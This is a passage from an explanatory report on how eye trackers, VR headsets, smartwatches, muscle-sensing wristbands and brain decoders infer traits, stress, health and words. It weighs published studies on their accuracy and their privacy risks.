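Most laboratory trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film its reflection on the cornea, the eye's clear front surface. When the eye turns, the centre of the pupil moves relative to this reflection. The user first looks at a few dots in known positions so that the software can convert this movement into a gaze point, the spot the eyes are pointing at. The software then divides the gaze points into fixations, when the eyes rest on one small area, and saccades, the rapid jumps in between. A saccade usually lasts 30 to 80 milliseconds, according to *Personality traits prediction based on eye movements while reading manga*. Trackers also record blinks and pupil width.

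Headsets such as the Apple Vision Pro and Samsung Galaxy XR have built-in eye trackers, and so do some smart glasses. Carmakers use cameras to check whether drivers are watching the road. An ordinary webcam has no infrared light and takes 30 to 60 pictures a second, while a laboratory tracker takes 500 to 2,000.

Webcams can locate gaze roughly. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested their company's tracker, Chiasm, on 505 people using their own computers. When people looked at pulsing dots in the nine positions the software had used for calibration, the average error was 2.4 cm, or about 2.3 degrees for someone sitting 60 cm from the screen. Laboratory trackers are accurate to about half a degree. With 13 still dots, Chiasm's error was 3.2 cm, and it rose to 3.8 cm after a three-minute game in which people moved their heads.

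A tracker with an error of 3 cm can often identify which advertisement a person is looking at, but not which word they are reading. WebGazer, a free tracker that missed by 4.5 cm in the same study, can calibrate itself from mouse clicks, because people usually look where they click. A website with camera permission therefore might not need to show visitors calibration dots. According to the review *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), researchers already use webcams to study attention to web pages, language comprehension and economic choices, but few of these studies have examined how good each participant's data are.

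### Why gaze gives away interest

People see fine detail only near the point of gaze, in an area that *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) puts at about six degrees across, so they have to point their eyes at whatever they want to see clearly. They do this several times a second, mostly without deciding to, so a shopper may look back at the same pair of shoes four times before deciding to buy them or mentioning them to anyone. People can avoid looking at one thing for a while, but they can't control every eye movement for an hour.

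Gaze shows where attention went more reliably than why it went there. Maynard and colleagues describe an app that shows advertisements for debt relief and infers money worries from unusually long looks. Bright colours, confusing small print or a friend's debts could hold a person's gaze for just as long. But the app controls what it displays, so it can show the same theme in many forms and test whether the long looks continue. That would rule out some other explanations, such as bright colours, but not concern about a friend's debts.

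### Pupil size, mental effort and fatigue

Pupils widen when people think hard, for instance while holding a long number in their heads. This widening is usually less than half a millimetre, whereas a change in light can alter the pupil's width by several millimetres. If someone's pupils widen as a new page opens, the page may be more demanding or darker. Excitement and some drugs also widen the pupils.

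Researchers can account for light's effect on pupil size by keeping the brightness constant, or by measuring how each person's pupils respond to different brightness levels at rest and subtracting that response. Keeping only the room lighting constant may not be enough. *Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking* (He, McKay and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the room lighting stayed constant while 25 people browsed a museum's collection on an iPad, but people who chose different photographs may still have looked at screens of different brightness. A headset controls nearly all the light that reaches the eyes, so it can correct for light better than a phone used outdoors.

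Researchers also infer mental workload from fixations. Maynard and colleagues list five such studies, none of them in virtual reality. Long fixations usually suggest deeper processing of whatever the person is looking at, but the person could be either fascinated or confused.

Driver fatigue is easier to detect because some of its signs are visible. Drowsy drivers blink more slowly and their eyelids droop, so a common measure is the share of time that the lids cover most of the pupil. A driver whose eyes are closed needs a warning whatever the cause. The measure can fail when a driver squints into the sun or wears dark glasses, and it misses drivers who stare at the road while thinking about something else.

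### Autism in young children

The best-tested medical use of gaze is diagnosing autism. On average, young autistic children look less at faces and other social information than other children do, but many individual children do not fit this pattern. In *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement*, Jones, Klaiman and colleagues (2023) tested whether gaze could still predict a particular child's diagnosis.

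Researchers recruited 499 children aged 16 to 30 months at six US specialist centres and obtained usable recordings from 475. Each child watched videos of social scenes while a device tracked their gaze. On the same day, specialists who had not seen the device's result assessed each child, and diagnosed autism in 221 of the 475. The device had a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 80.7%. Among the 335 children whose diagnosis the specialists felt certain about, sensitivity was 78.0% and specificity was 85.4%.

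The device, EarliPoint, is sold in the United States as an aid for clinicians. Its earlier authorisation covered only specialised centres for developmental disabilities. The FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices, removed that limit in March 2025 on the basis of the same study, although all the children in it had been referred to specialist clinics. About 76% of the children the device flagged in the study had autism, but the proportion would be far lower among toddlers in general, because far fewer of them have autism.

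In March 2026 the FDA extended the age range to seven years, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) and the full summary in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026). The new version can also return a "borderline" result, which means the child needs further assessment. Adding this category raised the sensitivity for the youngest children from 78.0% to 84.8%, but the device flagged the same 117 autistic children as before. The sensitivity rose because 12 autistic children the device had missed became borderline, and the calculation leaves borderline children out.

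The two studies behind the clearance included 1,064 children across both age groups. The accuracy figures exclude 252 whose diagnosis was uncertain and another 136 with borderline results. The device agreed with the specialists on 81% of the remaining 676. Calling an unclear result borderline is sensible, but the published accuracy describes the easier cases, and clinicians probably most want help with the harder ones.

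Other teams are testing similar methods. *Development and Validation of a Short Version Eye‐Tracking Paradigm*, from Qatar, reports that a much shorter test performed comparably for Arabic and English speakers across a wider age range. The 2026 review *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder* warns that poor calibration, a restless child or different hardware can change the result, and recommends using eye tracking alongside clinical diagnosis.

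### Personality

For *Eye Movements During Everyday Behavior Predict Personality Traits* (2018), Hoppe, Loetscher and colleagues gave students and staff at an Australian university a head-mounted eye tracker and five dollars, and asked them to walk across campus and buy something. They got usable recordings, averaging about 12 minutes, from 42 people. From each stretch of data they calculated 207 features, such as the average length of fixations, and trained a classifier to sort people into low, medium and high scorers on each personality trait.

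The researchers tested the classifier only on people outside the training data. They scored it by F1, which combines how often its answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. Chance was 33%. The classifier scored 49% for extraversion, 46% for agreeableness, 43% for conscientiousness and 40% for neuroticism. Its score for openness was 31%, slightly below chance.

The classifier's predictions were also fairly consistent. Those from the first and second halves of a recording had a correlation of 0.83 for extraversion and 0.64 for openness, even though the openness predictions were no better than guesses. People have stable habits of looking, so a classifier that relies on those habits can be consistently wrong. A user who got the same personality score every day might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was accurate.

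The 2026 museum study by He and colleagues reported F1 scores of 73% to 78% for the five traits when each person's recording supplied both training and test data. These scores look like a large improvement, but the tests could still have had the kind of data leakage that Brookshire and colleagues found with EEG, even though no stretch of data appeared in both sets. When He and colleagues kept whole people out of training, the scores fell to between 63% and 74%. Those scores also varied greatly depending on who was in the test group, with standard deviations of 8 to 25 percentage points. Each group had only about five people, since the 25 participants were split across five rounds of testing.

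Other results are less encouraging. Hedrih (2024), in *Researchers test machine learning's potential to reveal personality traits through eye tracking*, describes a Russian study of adolescents that predicted personality traits slightly better than chance. Le Bras, Allibe and Doré-Mazars (2024), in *The way we look at an image or a webpage*, found no correlation in 91 people between extraversion and any of their viewing measures, although extraversion was the trait that Hoppe and colleagues predicted best. Those two studies used different tasks, so both could be right. If so, a decoder trained on people walking to a shop might not work on people browsing a website.

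In *Visual exploration dynamics are low-dimensional and driven by intrinsic factors*, age, sex, education, cognitive test scores and personality together explained about 12% of the variation in people's eye-movement style. This is a group-level association, and part of it comes from age. Gaze probably carries some information about personality, but too little to justify a decision about an individual.

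### Sexual preferences, health and other sensitive traits

*What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* (Kröger et al., 2020) reviews research from many fields and reports that recorded eye activity may contain information about a person's identity, gender, age, ethnicity, body weight, personality, drug habits, emotions, skills, fears, interests, sexual preferences, and various physical and mental illnesses. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) cites similar findings on sexual preference, body mass index, health and cognitive load, and points out that the inferences depend on what the person is looking at.

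The catalogue is useful for identifying which kinds of information might leak, but it is a poor guide to how often a product would be right, because a study can be included for finding a difference between group averages. Suppose one group of viewers looks at pictures of men for an average of half a second longer than another group does. If individuals within each group differ by several seconds, the length of one person's look is weak evidence of which group they belong to. Measuring how often a product would be right would require a cross-person test like the one Jones and colleagues ran for autism.

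Weak inferences can still do harm. An advertiser can profit from guesses about sexual orientation that are only slightly better than chance, because wrong guesses cost it almost nothing. If a guess reaches a person's family or employer, it may put that person in danger whether or not it is correct.

### Recognising headset users by their movements

Headsets also track the position and angle of the head and both hands, typically 60 to 144 times a second. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether these movements identify people. They used recordings that 55,541 players had uploaded to a public leaderboard for Beat Saber, a game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music.

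The researchers trained a model on five minutes of movement per player and tested it on separate sessions. The model identified the right player out of all 55,541 in 94.33% of cases when given 100 seconds of movement, and in 73.20% when given ten seconds. Fixed attributes such as height can be enough to distinguish a few hundred people, but in a group this large the model also had to use differences in how people moved.

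This is a prediction about an individual, and it is far more accurate than anything gaze studies have achieved for personality. But the model could identify only people whose movements it had been trained on. Everyone also played the same game, and the model used information about the blocks they were trying to hit, so matching a person's movements across two different apps would probably be harder.

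A headset tracks head movements to draw the scene correctly, and multiplayer games send this data to a server and to other players. Someone using a false name might therefore be recognisable by their movements from another session where they used their real name. Anything an app inferred about the anonymous player could then be linked to that name.

### What headsets withhold and what still gets through

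Headset makers differ in how much gaze data they pass to apps. Maynard and colleagues compared four models.

| Headset | Gaze data available to apps |
|---|---|
| Meta Quest Pro | Raw gaze, subject to permission or system settings |
| Varjo XR-4 | Raw gaze, subject to permission or system settings |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | Coarse or fine gaze, depending on the permission |
| Apple Vision Pro | Only the resulting action, such as which item the user selected |

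Apple's approach protects the most revealing part of the record, everything the user looked at but did not select. Permission prompts protect less, because users have to decide before they know what an app will infer. An app with permission can also pass the data on. *From Gaze to Data* (2025) discusses the privacy risks of using gaze to inform generative AI models, since gaze can reveal cognitive states, emotions and medical conditions.

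Apps may be able to infer where a user is looking even when the headset withholds gaze data. Many headsets save computing power by drawing only the area around the gaze point in full detail, so the graphics workload depends on where the user looks. Apps can usually read performance figures that reflect this workload. Using only such figures, Maynard and colleagues estimated gaze with average errors of 1.1 to 4.4 degrees on two headsets and a desktop computer, comparable to a typical headset tracker. They did not run the attack on the Vision Pro, but they argue that the device meets the same conditions. They also built a simple detector that reliably recognised the attack, so platforms could screen apps for it.

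Observers can also infer where a headset wearer is looking. The head tends to move with the eyes, and *GAZEleak* (2026) reports that an observer can use head movements to infer passcodes that a wearer enters by looking at the keys. It also describes earlier work in which researchers inferred a Vision Pro user's gaze from the eyes of their animated avatar in a video call.

Device makers can blur gaze data by adding random noise or by recording gaze less often and less precisely. Successive gaze points are usually close together, so averaging them can remove some of the noise. In experiments, coarser recording has made users harder to identify, but even infrequent readings can show which objects hold a person's attention. Blurring only the gaze data also leaves data from the other sensors unprotected. Maynard and colleagues cite work by Aziz and colleagues in which headset users could still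 be recognised when only some of the sensor data was protected.

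## What can watches, rings and wristbands reveal?

Watches and rings record the body for weeks or months, which headbands and eye trackers seldom do. AI models can use these records to estimate a wearer's age closely, tell men from women almost without error, and detect signs of smoking and pregnancy. They can also sort people by symptoms of depression, though with many mistakes. A watch's stress score does not reliably show how stressed its wearer feels at that moment. Wristbands that sense muscle activity instead decode movements that the wearer makes on purpose.

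### From pulse to stress score

Software finds the peak of each pulse in the optical sensor's signal and times the gaps between peaks. Suppose four successive gaps last 800, 850, 810 and 840 milliseconds. Their average is 825 milliseconds, so the heart is beating about 73 times a minute. A common measure of heart rate variability, the RMSSD, uses the differences between neighbouring gaps, which here are 50, 40 and 30 milliseconds:

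RMSSD = √[(50² + 40² + 30²) / 3] ≈ 41 milliseconds

The nerves that slow the heart make the gaps between beats lengthen and shorten with each breath. These nerves are less active during exertion, fever and fear, so the RMSSD, a measure of how much successive gaps differ, tends to fall in all three.

Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* that software in Google's Fitbit and Pixel watches reduces the readings from five sensors to 34 numbers a minute, including heart rate, steps and skin temperature. The watches don't keep the raw readings, which saves battery and storage.

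| What the sensor measures | What software calculates | What an app may call it |
|---|---|---|
| Light returning from the skin | Heart rate and its variability | Stress, recovery |
| Current crossing the skin | Skin conductance level | Arousal, stress |
| Skin temperature | Difference from the wearer's usual level | Readiness, possible illness |
| Acceleration of the wrist | Steps and periods of stillness | Activity, sleep |

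Watches, rings and wristbands can measure heart rate and temperature, and a better instrument can check those readings. They infer sleep stages from movement and pulse without recording the brain, but a sleep laboratory can check the result. No instrument can check a stress score in the same way, because stress, as most people use the word, is partly a feeling.

Garmin's watches produce a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, based on heart rate, heart rate variability and activity. Garmin labels scores up to 25 as rest and scores above 75 as high stress. The formula comes from Firstbeat Technologies, which has not published enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. Another Garmin score, Body Battery, is meant to track the wearer's energy reserves. The readiness scores on other watches and rings typically combine overnight pulse, temperature and sleep with recent activity. The manufacturer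 decides how much each counts, so the score is an interpretation even when the sensors are accurate.

### Stress in the laboratory and in daily life

Laboratory results can overstate how easy it is to detect stress. WESAD, a dataset that Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues published in 2018, contains recordings of 15 people who read quietly, watched funny clips, and gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel. The best classifier separated stress from the other conditions with 93% accuracy in people outside the training data. But speaking to a panel is a strong stressor, talking itself changes breathing and heart rate, and the classifier only had to distinguish this condition from quiet reading and watching comedy. In daily life, stairs, coffee, arguments and football matches also affect the signals a watch records.

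Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, tested Garmin's score under those conditions. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for 85 days and answered four short surveys a day on their phones. They rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The researchers compared each rating with Garmin's average stress score in the half hour around it. For this analysis, 730 students provided enough data.

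When a student's felt stress rose by one point, the watch's score rose by an average of 0.49 points out of 100. Going from no stress to the maximum would add about three points. The standardized link was 0.026, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Time of day mattered far more, since evening scores were about 23 points higher than morning scores. The link also varied between students. If it follows a bell curve, as the researchers assumed, about a third of the students had scores that tended to fall when they felt more stressed.

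The researchers repeated the analysis with 15 combinations of time window and timing, and the effect never exceeded 0.67 points. Other watch measures matched students' reports more closely. Body Battery fell when students felt tired, with a standardized association of −0.082. When students rated their sleep one point better than usual, the watch had recorded about 20 more minutes of sleep, an association of 0.26.

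Siepe and colleagues offer several explanations, including that a raised heart rate is not specific to worry and that "stress" may mean different things in physiology and in ordinary speech. They cite a study in which Garmin stress scores rose after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The body was probably responding to the vaccine, so the scores may have accurately reflected people's physical state but not how they felt.

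The score itself may also be flawed. About 57% of all readings were 25 or lower, and unusually many were exactly 25, the highest value that Garmin counts as rest. The researchers suspect that Garmin may want to avoid telling customers too often that they are stressed. The surveys also relied on a single question about stress. The average answer was only 2.4 out of 7, and the study excluded students with moderate or severe depression, so its results don't show whether a watch could detect rarer and stronger stress, such as a panic attack.

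*Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that Garmin's stress score was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people felt, and that plain heart rate had a stronger link with their reports. Garmin's processing may discard some of the information in the pulse. There is "no such thing as objective data", according to a Leiden University statement (2025) about the student study, which rejects the idea that wearable data can be an objective replacement for asking people how they feel, though researchers often treat it that way.

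### Models trained on unlabelled wearable data

Garmin calculates its score with a fixed formula. Apple and Google have both built signal foundation models, which can instead learn patterns in data from far more people than any laboratory could recruit.

| Model | Year | People | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's pulse and heart-current models | 2023 | About 141,000 | Recordings spanning about three years |
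| Google's Large Sensor Model | 2024 | 165,000 | 40 million hours |
| Apple's behaviour model | 2025 | 162,000 | 2.5 billion hours |
| Google's SensorFM | 2026 | 5 million | 2 billion hours |

Apple trained its first models on raw pulse recordings and on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity (*Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*, 2023). *BCG-FM* (2026), a paper on bed sensors, reports that a later version of the pulse model used data from 213,000 people to estimate age. Google's first model learned to fill in missing readings and recognise types of exercise (*Scaling Wearable Foundation Models*, 2024). Google has since trained a related model, SensorLM, to connect wearable data with language.

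SensorFM learns by masked prediction, as most of the EEG models do. The network and its training data have to grow together for results to improve. With data from 5,000 people, the largest network had an average AUC of 0.63 on Google's yes-or-no tasks, worse than the smallest network's 0.66. With data from 5 million people, the largest reached 0.75, while the smallest was still at 0.66.

Apple's behaviour model, described in *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025), is trained differently. It turns each week of hourly values for 27 quantities, such as steps, walking speed and resting heart rate, into a list of numbers. Training makes lists from two weeks of the same person's life more alike and lists from different people less alike. The network therefore learns to detect whatever stays the same about a person from week to week, so its lists probably capture lasting traits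 better than passing moods.

### What the models predict well

Age and sex are the easiest traits to infer. Apple's pulse model estimated age with an average error of 2.9 years, or 2.5 years when combined with the behaviour model. Google's model had an average error of 3.9 years. Apple's pulse model also predicted sex with an AUC of 0.997. The behaviour model scored even higher on sex, but some of its inputs come from formulas that already use the wearer's age and sex, so the pulse result is better evidence.

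Narayanswamy and colleagues tested SensorFM on 35 targets, using data from 13,985 people in three studies. They always tested it on people whose data had not been used to train the final layer. For most targets, they also trained a model that used only age, sex, body mass index and race. Comparing the two models shows how much the watch data adds to facts a company may already have.

| Target | AUC from demographics alone | AUC from watch data alone |
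|---|---|---|
| Currently working | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Smoking | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Taking medication for depression or anxiety | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| On Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Diagnosed with high blood pressure | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Above a cut-off on a depression questionnaire | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Above a cut-off on a stress questionnaire | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Above a cut-off on an anxiety questionnaire | 0.64 | 0.70 |

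Watch data improves predictions most for employment, smoking, medication use and insurance status. Employment clearly affects when people get up and how they move on weekdays. Being on Medicaid doesn't itself change the body's signals, so the model must be using habits or health problems that are more common among people with low incomes. An insurer or lender might find a guess about Medicaid status more valuable than a stress score.

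Medication for depression or anxiety is easier to infer than the symptoms. Some of these drugs change heart rate or sleep, so a model may be detecting the drug rather than the mood. Such a model would be poor at finding people who are ill but untreated.

Apple's models can also detect some changes in one person over time. Together, the pulse and behaviour models had an AUC of 0.92 for pregnancy, 0.76 for a recent respiratory infection and 0.69 for a recent injury. Pregnancy changes both the heart and the way a person walks, which may be why the two models did better together than alone.

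A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. About 1% of the weeks in the pregnancy test came from pregnant participants. If the scores for pregnant and other weeks follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.92 allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each. Among 1,000 weeks of data, the model would flag about nine of the ten or so pregnant weeks and about 158 others, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct.

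Accuracy also differed by race. For pregnancy, the combined models had an AUC of 0.93 for white participants and 0.71 for Black participants. The figure for Black participants is based on few pregnancies, but their AUC was also lower for infections, at 0.63 compared with 0.76. Erturk and colleagues acknowledge that ethnic minorities were underrepresented in the study.

A lasting trait or condition may not change the pulse or daily movement enough for a model to recognise it from watch data. Google's estimates of average blood sugar correlated with laboratory tests at only 0.29, and its estimates of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, at 0.27. Apple's combined models reached an AUC of 0.65 for asthma, compared with 0.62 for simple weekly averages and demographics.

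### Depression

Depression often changes sleep, movement and time spent at home, so researchers have tried for years to detect it from phones and wearables. Many of their studies each followed only one group of people for a short period. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) released several years of data and compared 18 algorithms for detecting depression across different users and years. The algorithms showed some promise but did not generalise well enough, and neither did methods designed to help models work on new populations.

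Testing a model on students from another year is a harder test than holding out a few people from one study. Those students may have different timetables or newer phones, or be living through a pandemic. A model that has learned that depressed students stay at home, for example, would fail in a year when all students do.

More recent results are mixed. Siepe and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Price and colleagues predicted depressive symptoms from wrist movement in the general population and in patients, and some of the predictions were no better than chance. The large foundation models do better. SensorFM had an AUC of 0.73 for identifying people who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. Apple's combined models had an AUC of 0.80 for identifying people with a history of depression, compared with 0.73 for simple weekly averages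 and demographics.

Under the same bell-curve assumption, SensorFM's AUC of 0.73 allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 66% each. In the study, 29% of participants scored above the cut-off, which would be 292 people in a group of 1,000. The model would flag about 194 of those 292, along with about 237 of the other 708. These estimates fit the F1 score of 0.54 that Google's researchers report. A flag would therefore raise the probability that someone is above the cut-off from 29% to about 45%, and a short questionnaire would be a more direct way to find out.

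Neither company's result meets the challenge that Xu and colleagues set. SensorFM's depression test used Fitbit users in one US study, and Apple's used participants in another. Both tests also compare different people, which Narayanswamy and colleagues warn is not the same as forecasting for an individual. A model can learn that people who sleep irregularly are more often depressed without being able to detect when a particular wearer's depression begins or lifts.

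### Lasting facts and passing feelings

With EEG, passing states such as sleep were easier to infer than lasting traits. Watches show nearly the opposite pattern, partly because they record for so long. If random errors on different days are independent, averaging reduces them:

error in the average = error on one day / √(number of days)

Google's mental health study recorded each participant for four weeks. Averaging over 28 days reduces the random error to about a fifth of its size on a single day and makes habits such as late nights or long walks easier to see. A model that has to judge how someone feels at 3 p.m. has only the readings from around that time, which may be affected if the wearer has just climbed the stairs.

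The labels help as well, because people know their age exactly but can only estimate how stressed they are.

Stress estimates from Google's SensorFM had a correlation of 0.46 with a questionnaire about stress over the past month, so they explained about 21% of the variation between people. Estimates based on demographics alone had a correlation of 0.38. In the Dutch study, how stressed people felt in the moment explained only about 0.1% of the variation in Garmin's score once the researchers left out the time of day. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Google trained its model to match the questionnaire while Garmin used a general formula. A model trained on momentary reports might do better than Garmin's.

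Google had data to test whether SensorFM can infer mood at a given moment, since participants in two of its three studies reported their mood up to three times a day. But all 35 of SensorFM's published tests assess a person overall rather than at a particular moment. The evidence against momentary mood scores is therefore strongest for Garmin's formula and weaker for the newest models, whose makers have not yet shown that they can infer momentary mood.

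### A wristband that reads hand movements

Meta's muscle-sensing wristband has a more direct link between the signal it measures and what it infers. The nerve cells that control the hand start in the spinal cord and send fibres down the arm to the muscles. Each impulse in a fibre sets off electrical activity in the muscle, which electrodes in the wristband detect through the skin. Meta (2026) explains that reading the muscles also means reading the nerve signals that reach them. The wristband does not record the brain, so whether its signals count as neural data depends on which law applies.

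Muscles produce electricity even when a contraction is too slight to see, so the wristband can respond to very small movements. It cannot detect a plan if the brain sends no signal to the hand.

Meta published its results in the journal *Nature* in 2025. According to heise online's *Meta turns the wrist into a computer interface*, the training data came from more than 6,500 people. Neural networks learned to match these people's muscle signals to movements such as turning the wrist, pinching the fingers and tracing letters. An earlier version of the paper, *A generic noninvasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, reports that the people who tested the wristband were not in the training set and did not calibrate it first.

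Between that version and the final one, a typical user's cursor control improved from one target every two seconds to about two every three seconds, and handwriting from 17 to 20.9 words a minute. Gesture speed stayed at about 0.9 recognised gestures a second. People type about 36 words a minute on a phone, according to Scimex's *Could you swap your mouse and keyboard for a smart bracelet?*, so writing with the wristband is slower but usable. Adding a small amount of data from the wearer improved handwriting recognition by up to 16%, according to Meta's *Control Shift*.

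These results are strong for people outside the training data, and the task explains much of the difference from stress scores. The nerve signal causes the movement, so the decoder has little to infer. The labels are reliable because the experimenters know which movement they asked for. Users can also see what the computer did and adjust their next movement to help the decoder, whereas someone whose watch misjudges their stress has no comparable way to correct it.

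## How close are machines to reading words and thoughts?

Electrodes implanted in the brain can turn attempted speech into text almost without error, but they make many mistakes with imagined sentences. Scanners outside the head can recover the gist of a story someone hears, or about six in ten of the words someone types. All these systems need the person's cooperation, and many use a language model that writes fluent sentences whatever the brain signal contains. Laboratory EEG does much worse, and a consumer headband records less than laboratory EEG.

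How close a machine comes to reading words depends as much on what the person is doing as on the sensor. In perceived speech, people hear or read words that the experimenter already knows. In attempted speech, a person with paralysis tries to talk, and the brain produces commands for the mouth even if no intelligible sound comes out. In imagined or inner speech, the only one of the three that is private in the ordinary sense, people say words silently without trying to move.

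The usual measure of success is the word error rate, which is the number of words a decoder gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct text.

### Implants and attempted speech

In 2021, Moses and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a person with paralysis, using a 50-word vocabulary, with a median word error rate of 25.6% (cited in Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026, *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*). Newer implants do far better. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job.

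When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99% of them right using a 125,000-word vocabulary. He rated 92% of the system's sentences from his own conversations as at least mostly correct, which is probably a better guide to everyday use.

Other teams are extending the method. Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026) reports an implant that decodes attempted typing. In September 2026 Paradromics, an American company, announced that the first participant in its trial had used its implant to speak in real time, including on a phone call with her grandchildren.

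### Implants and inner speech

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested whether such implants also pick up inner speech. Their four participants, three with ALS and one stroke survivor, had tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. The first test used seven short words, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For one participant, a simple classifier recognised 97.9% of attempted words and 72.6% of imagined ones. Inner speech produced a pattern of activity much like that of attempted speech, but weaker.

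The researchers then gave three participants whole sentences to imagine, and the system decoded the sentences in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of the participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates between 26% and 54%. Training used up to an hour of imagined sentences per person, in addition to earlier recordings of attempted speech.

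The researchers also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. One participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, the electrodes picked up information about all three arrows. They detected none when she memorised only one arrow or a drawing of three lines, so planning the hand movement does not explain the result. She was probably repeating the directions silently. A second participant showed a weaker effect.

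In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour. The decoder could output only numbers, and its language model treated each number independently, so it did not favour an ascending series. The decoded numbers still rose as the participants counted.

Freer thoughts were much harder to decode. The decoder produced more words when Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think of something like a favourite film quotation than when they asked them to clear their minds. Most of the output was gibberish, and the researchers did not publish it because they could not tell whether it matched what participants had been thinking. Although they could detect counting and silent rehearsal, they could not decode intelligible sentences from free thought.

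### The mental password

A decoder trained only on attempted speech also responded to inner speech, so it might reveal something users meant to keep to themselves. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. One, for people who communicate by attempted speech, was to train the decoder on examples of inner speech labelled as silence. The decoder learned to ignore inner speech in recorded data, helped by a separate signal in the motor cortex that differs between attempted and imagined speech.

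For people who communicate by inner speech, the researchers used a mental password, a chosen keyword that the user imagines to unlock the system. In real-time tests with one participant, the system responded correctly 98.75% of the time, equivalent to one mistake in 80 trials.

Both safeguards prevent accidental output, but someone with access to the raw recordings could still run a different decoder on them, because the implant has to keep recording to detect the keyword.

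### Functional MRI and the gist of a story

fMRI needs no surgery, but blood oxygen changes so slowly that one reading reflects several words. In 2023 Tang and colleagues therefore built a decoder that aims at meaning instead of exact wording. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) explains that they recorded three people listening to 16 hours of stories and trained a separate decoder for each.

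*Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) describes a decoder that uses a model trained to predict a person's brain responses from the words they hear. To interpret a new scan, the decoder generates possible word sequences and keeps those whose predicted responses best match the recorded ones.

When a speaker in one story said they had no driver's licence yet, the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It got the topic right but changed "I" to "she", an error that would matter a great deal in a police interview. The decoder could also identify which of five short stories a participant was imagining, but choosing among five known answers is much easier than reading an unknown thought.

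Participants could stop the decoder from reproducing the story they were hearing by naming and imagining animals or by telling themselves a different story. A decoder trained on one person also failed when used on another.

That second protection has since weakened. For a 2025 study, Tang and Huth trained decoders on ten hours of recordings from each of a few people, then built a converter that maps a new person's brain activity onto theirs. The new person needed only 70 minutes in the scanner and could spend that time watching silent Pixar films, according to Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts*. In Tang and Huth's 2024 paper, decoders adapted with films were less accurate, scoring 8.3 standard deviations above chance, compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data.

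In *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, Airhart (2025) reports that the faster method still needs willing participants and that its output is unusable if they think about something else. But people can resist only if they know that someone is trying to decode their brain activity, and they have to keep up the effort. Consent is also harder to judge. Tang and Huth warn that the kind of data collected no longer reveals what someone could decode with it. For example, a volunteer who agrees to watch silent films may not realise that the scans can help decode language.

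### Pictures and films

Researchers use similar methods to decode what people see. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* describes a single model that handles pictures, captions and mental imagery. *NeuroFusion*, another fMRI decoder, adapted to a new dataset with as little as 25% of its training data.

Researchers can image brain activity without an MRI scanner by shining light through the scalp. *Visual Semantic Encoding and Identification of Naturalistic Movies* used this method to identify which film clip a person had watched, and beat chance with only ten minutes of training data. Results were strong for four participants and weaker for two. The system chose among known clips, so it did not have to describe an unfamiliar scene.

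### Typing with MEG and EEG

MEG and EEG can follow fast actions such as typing. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 35 healthy volunteers to memorise short sentences and type them during MEG or EEG recordings. Their system, Meta's Brain2Qwerty, got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Its error rate ranged across participants from 19% to 45% with MEG and from 61% to 71% with EEG. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) gives slightly lower average error rates of 29% for MEG and 65% for EEG.

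If errors fell at random, a system that got 29% of characters wrong would spell a five-letter word correctly about 18% of the time (0.71⁵). At EEG's 65% error rate, that falls to about 0.5%. Real errors tend to cluster, so both figures are probably too low, but an EEG system would still get most words wrong.

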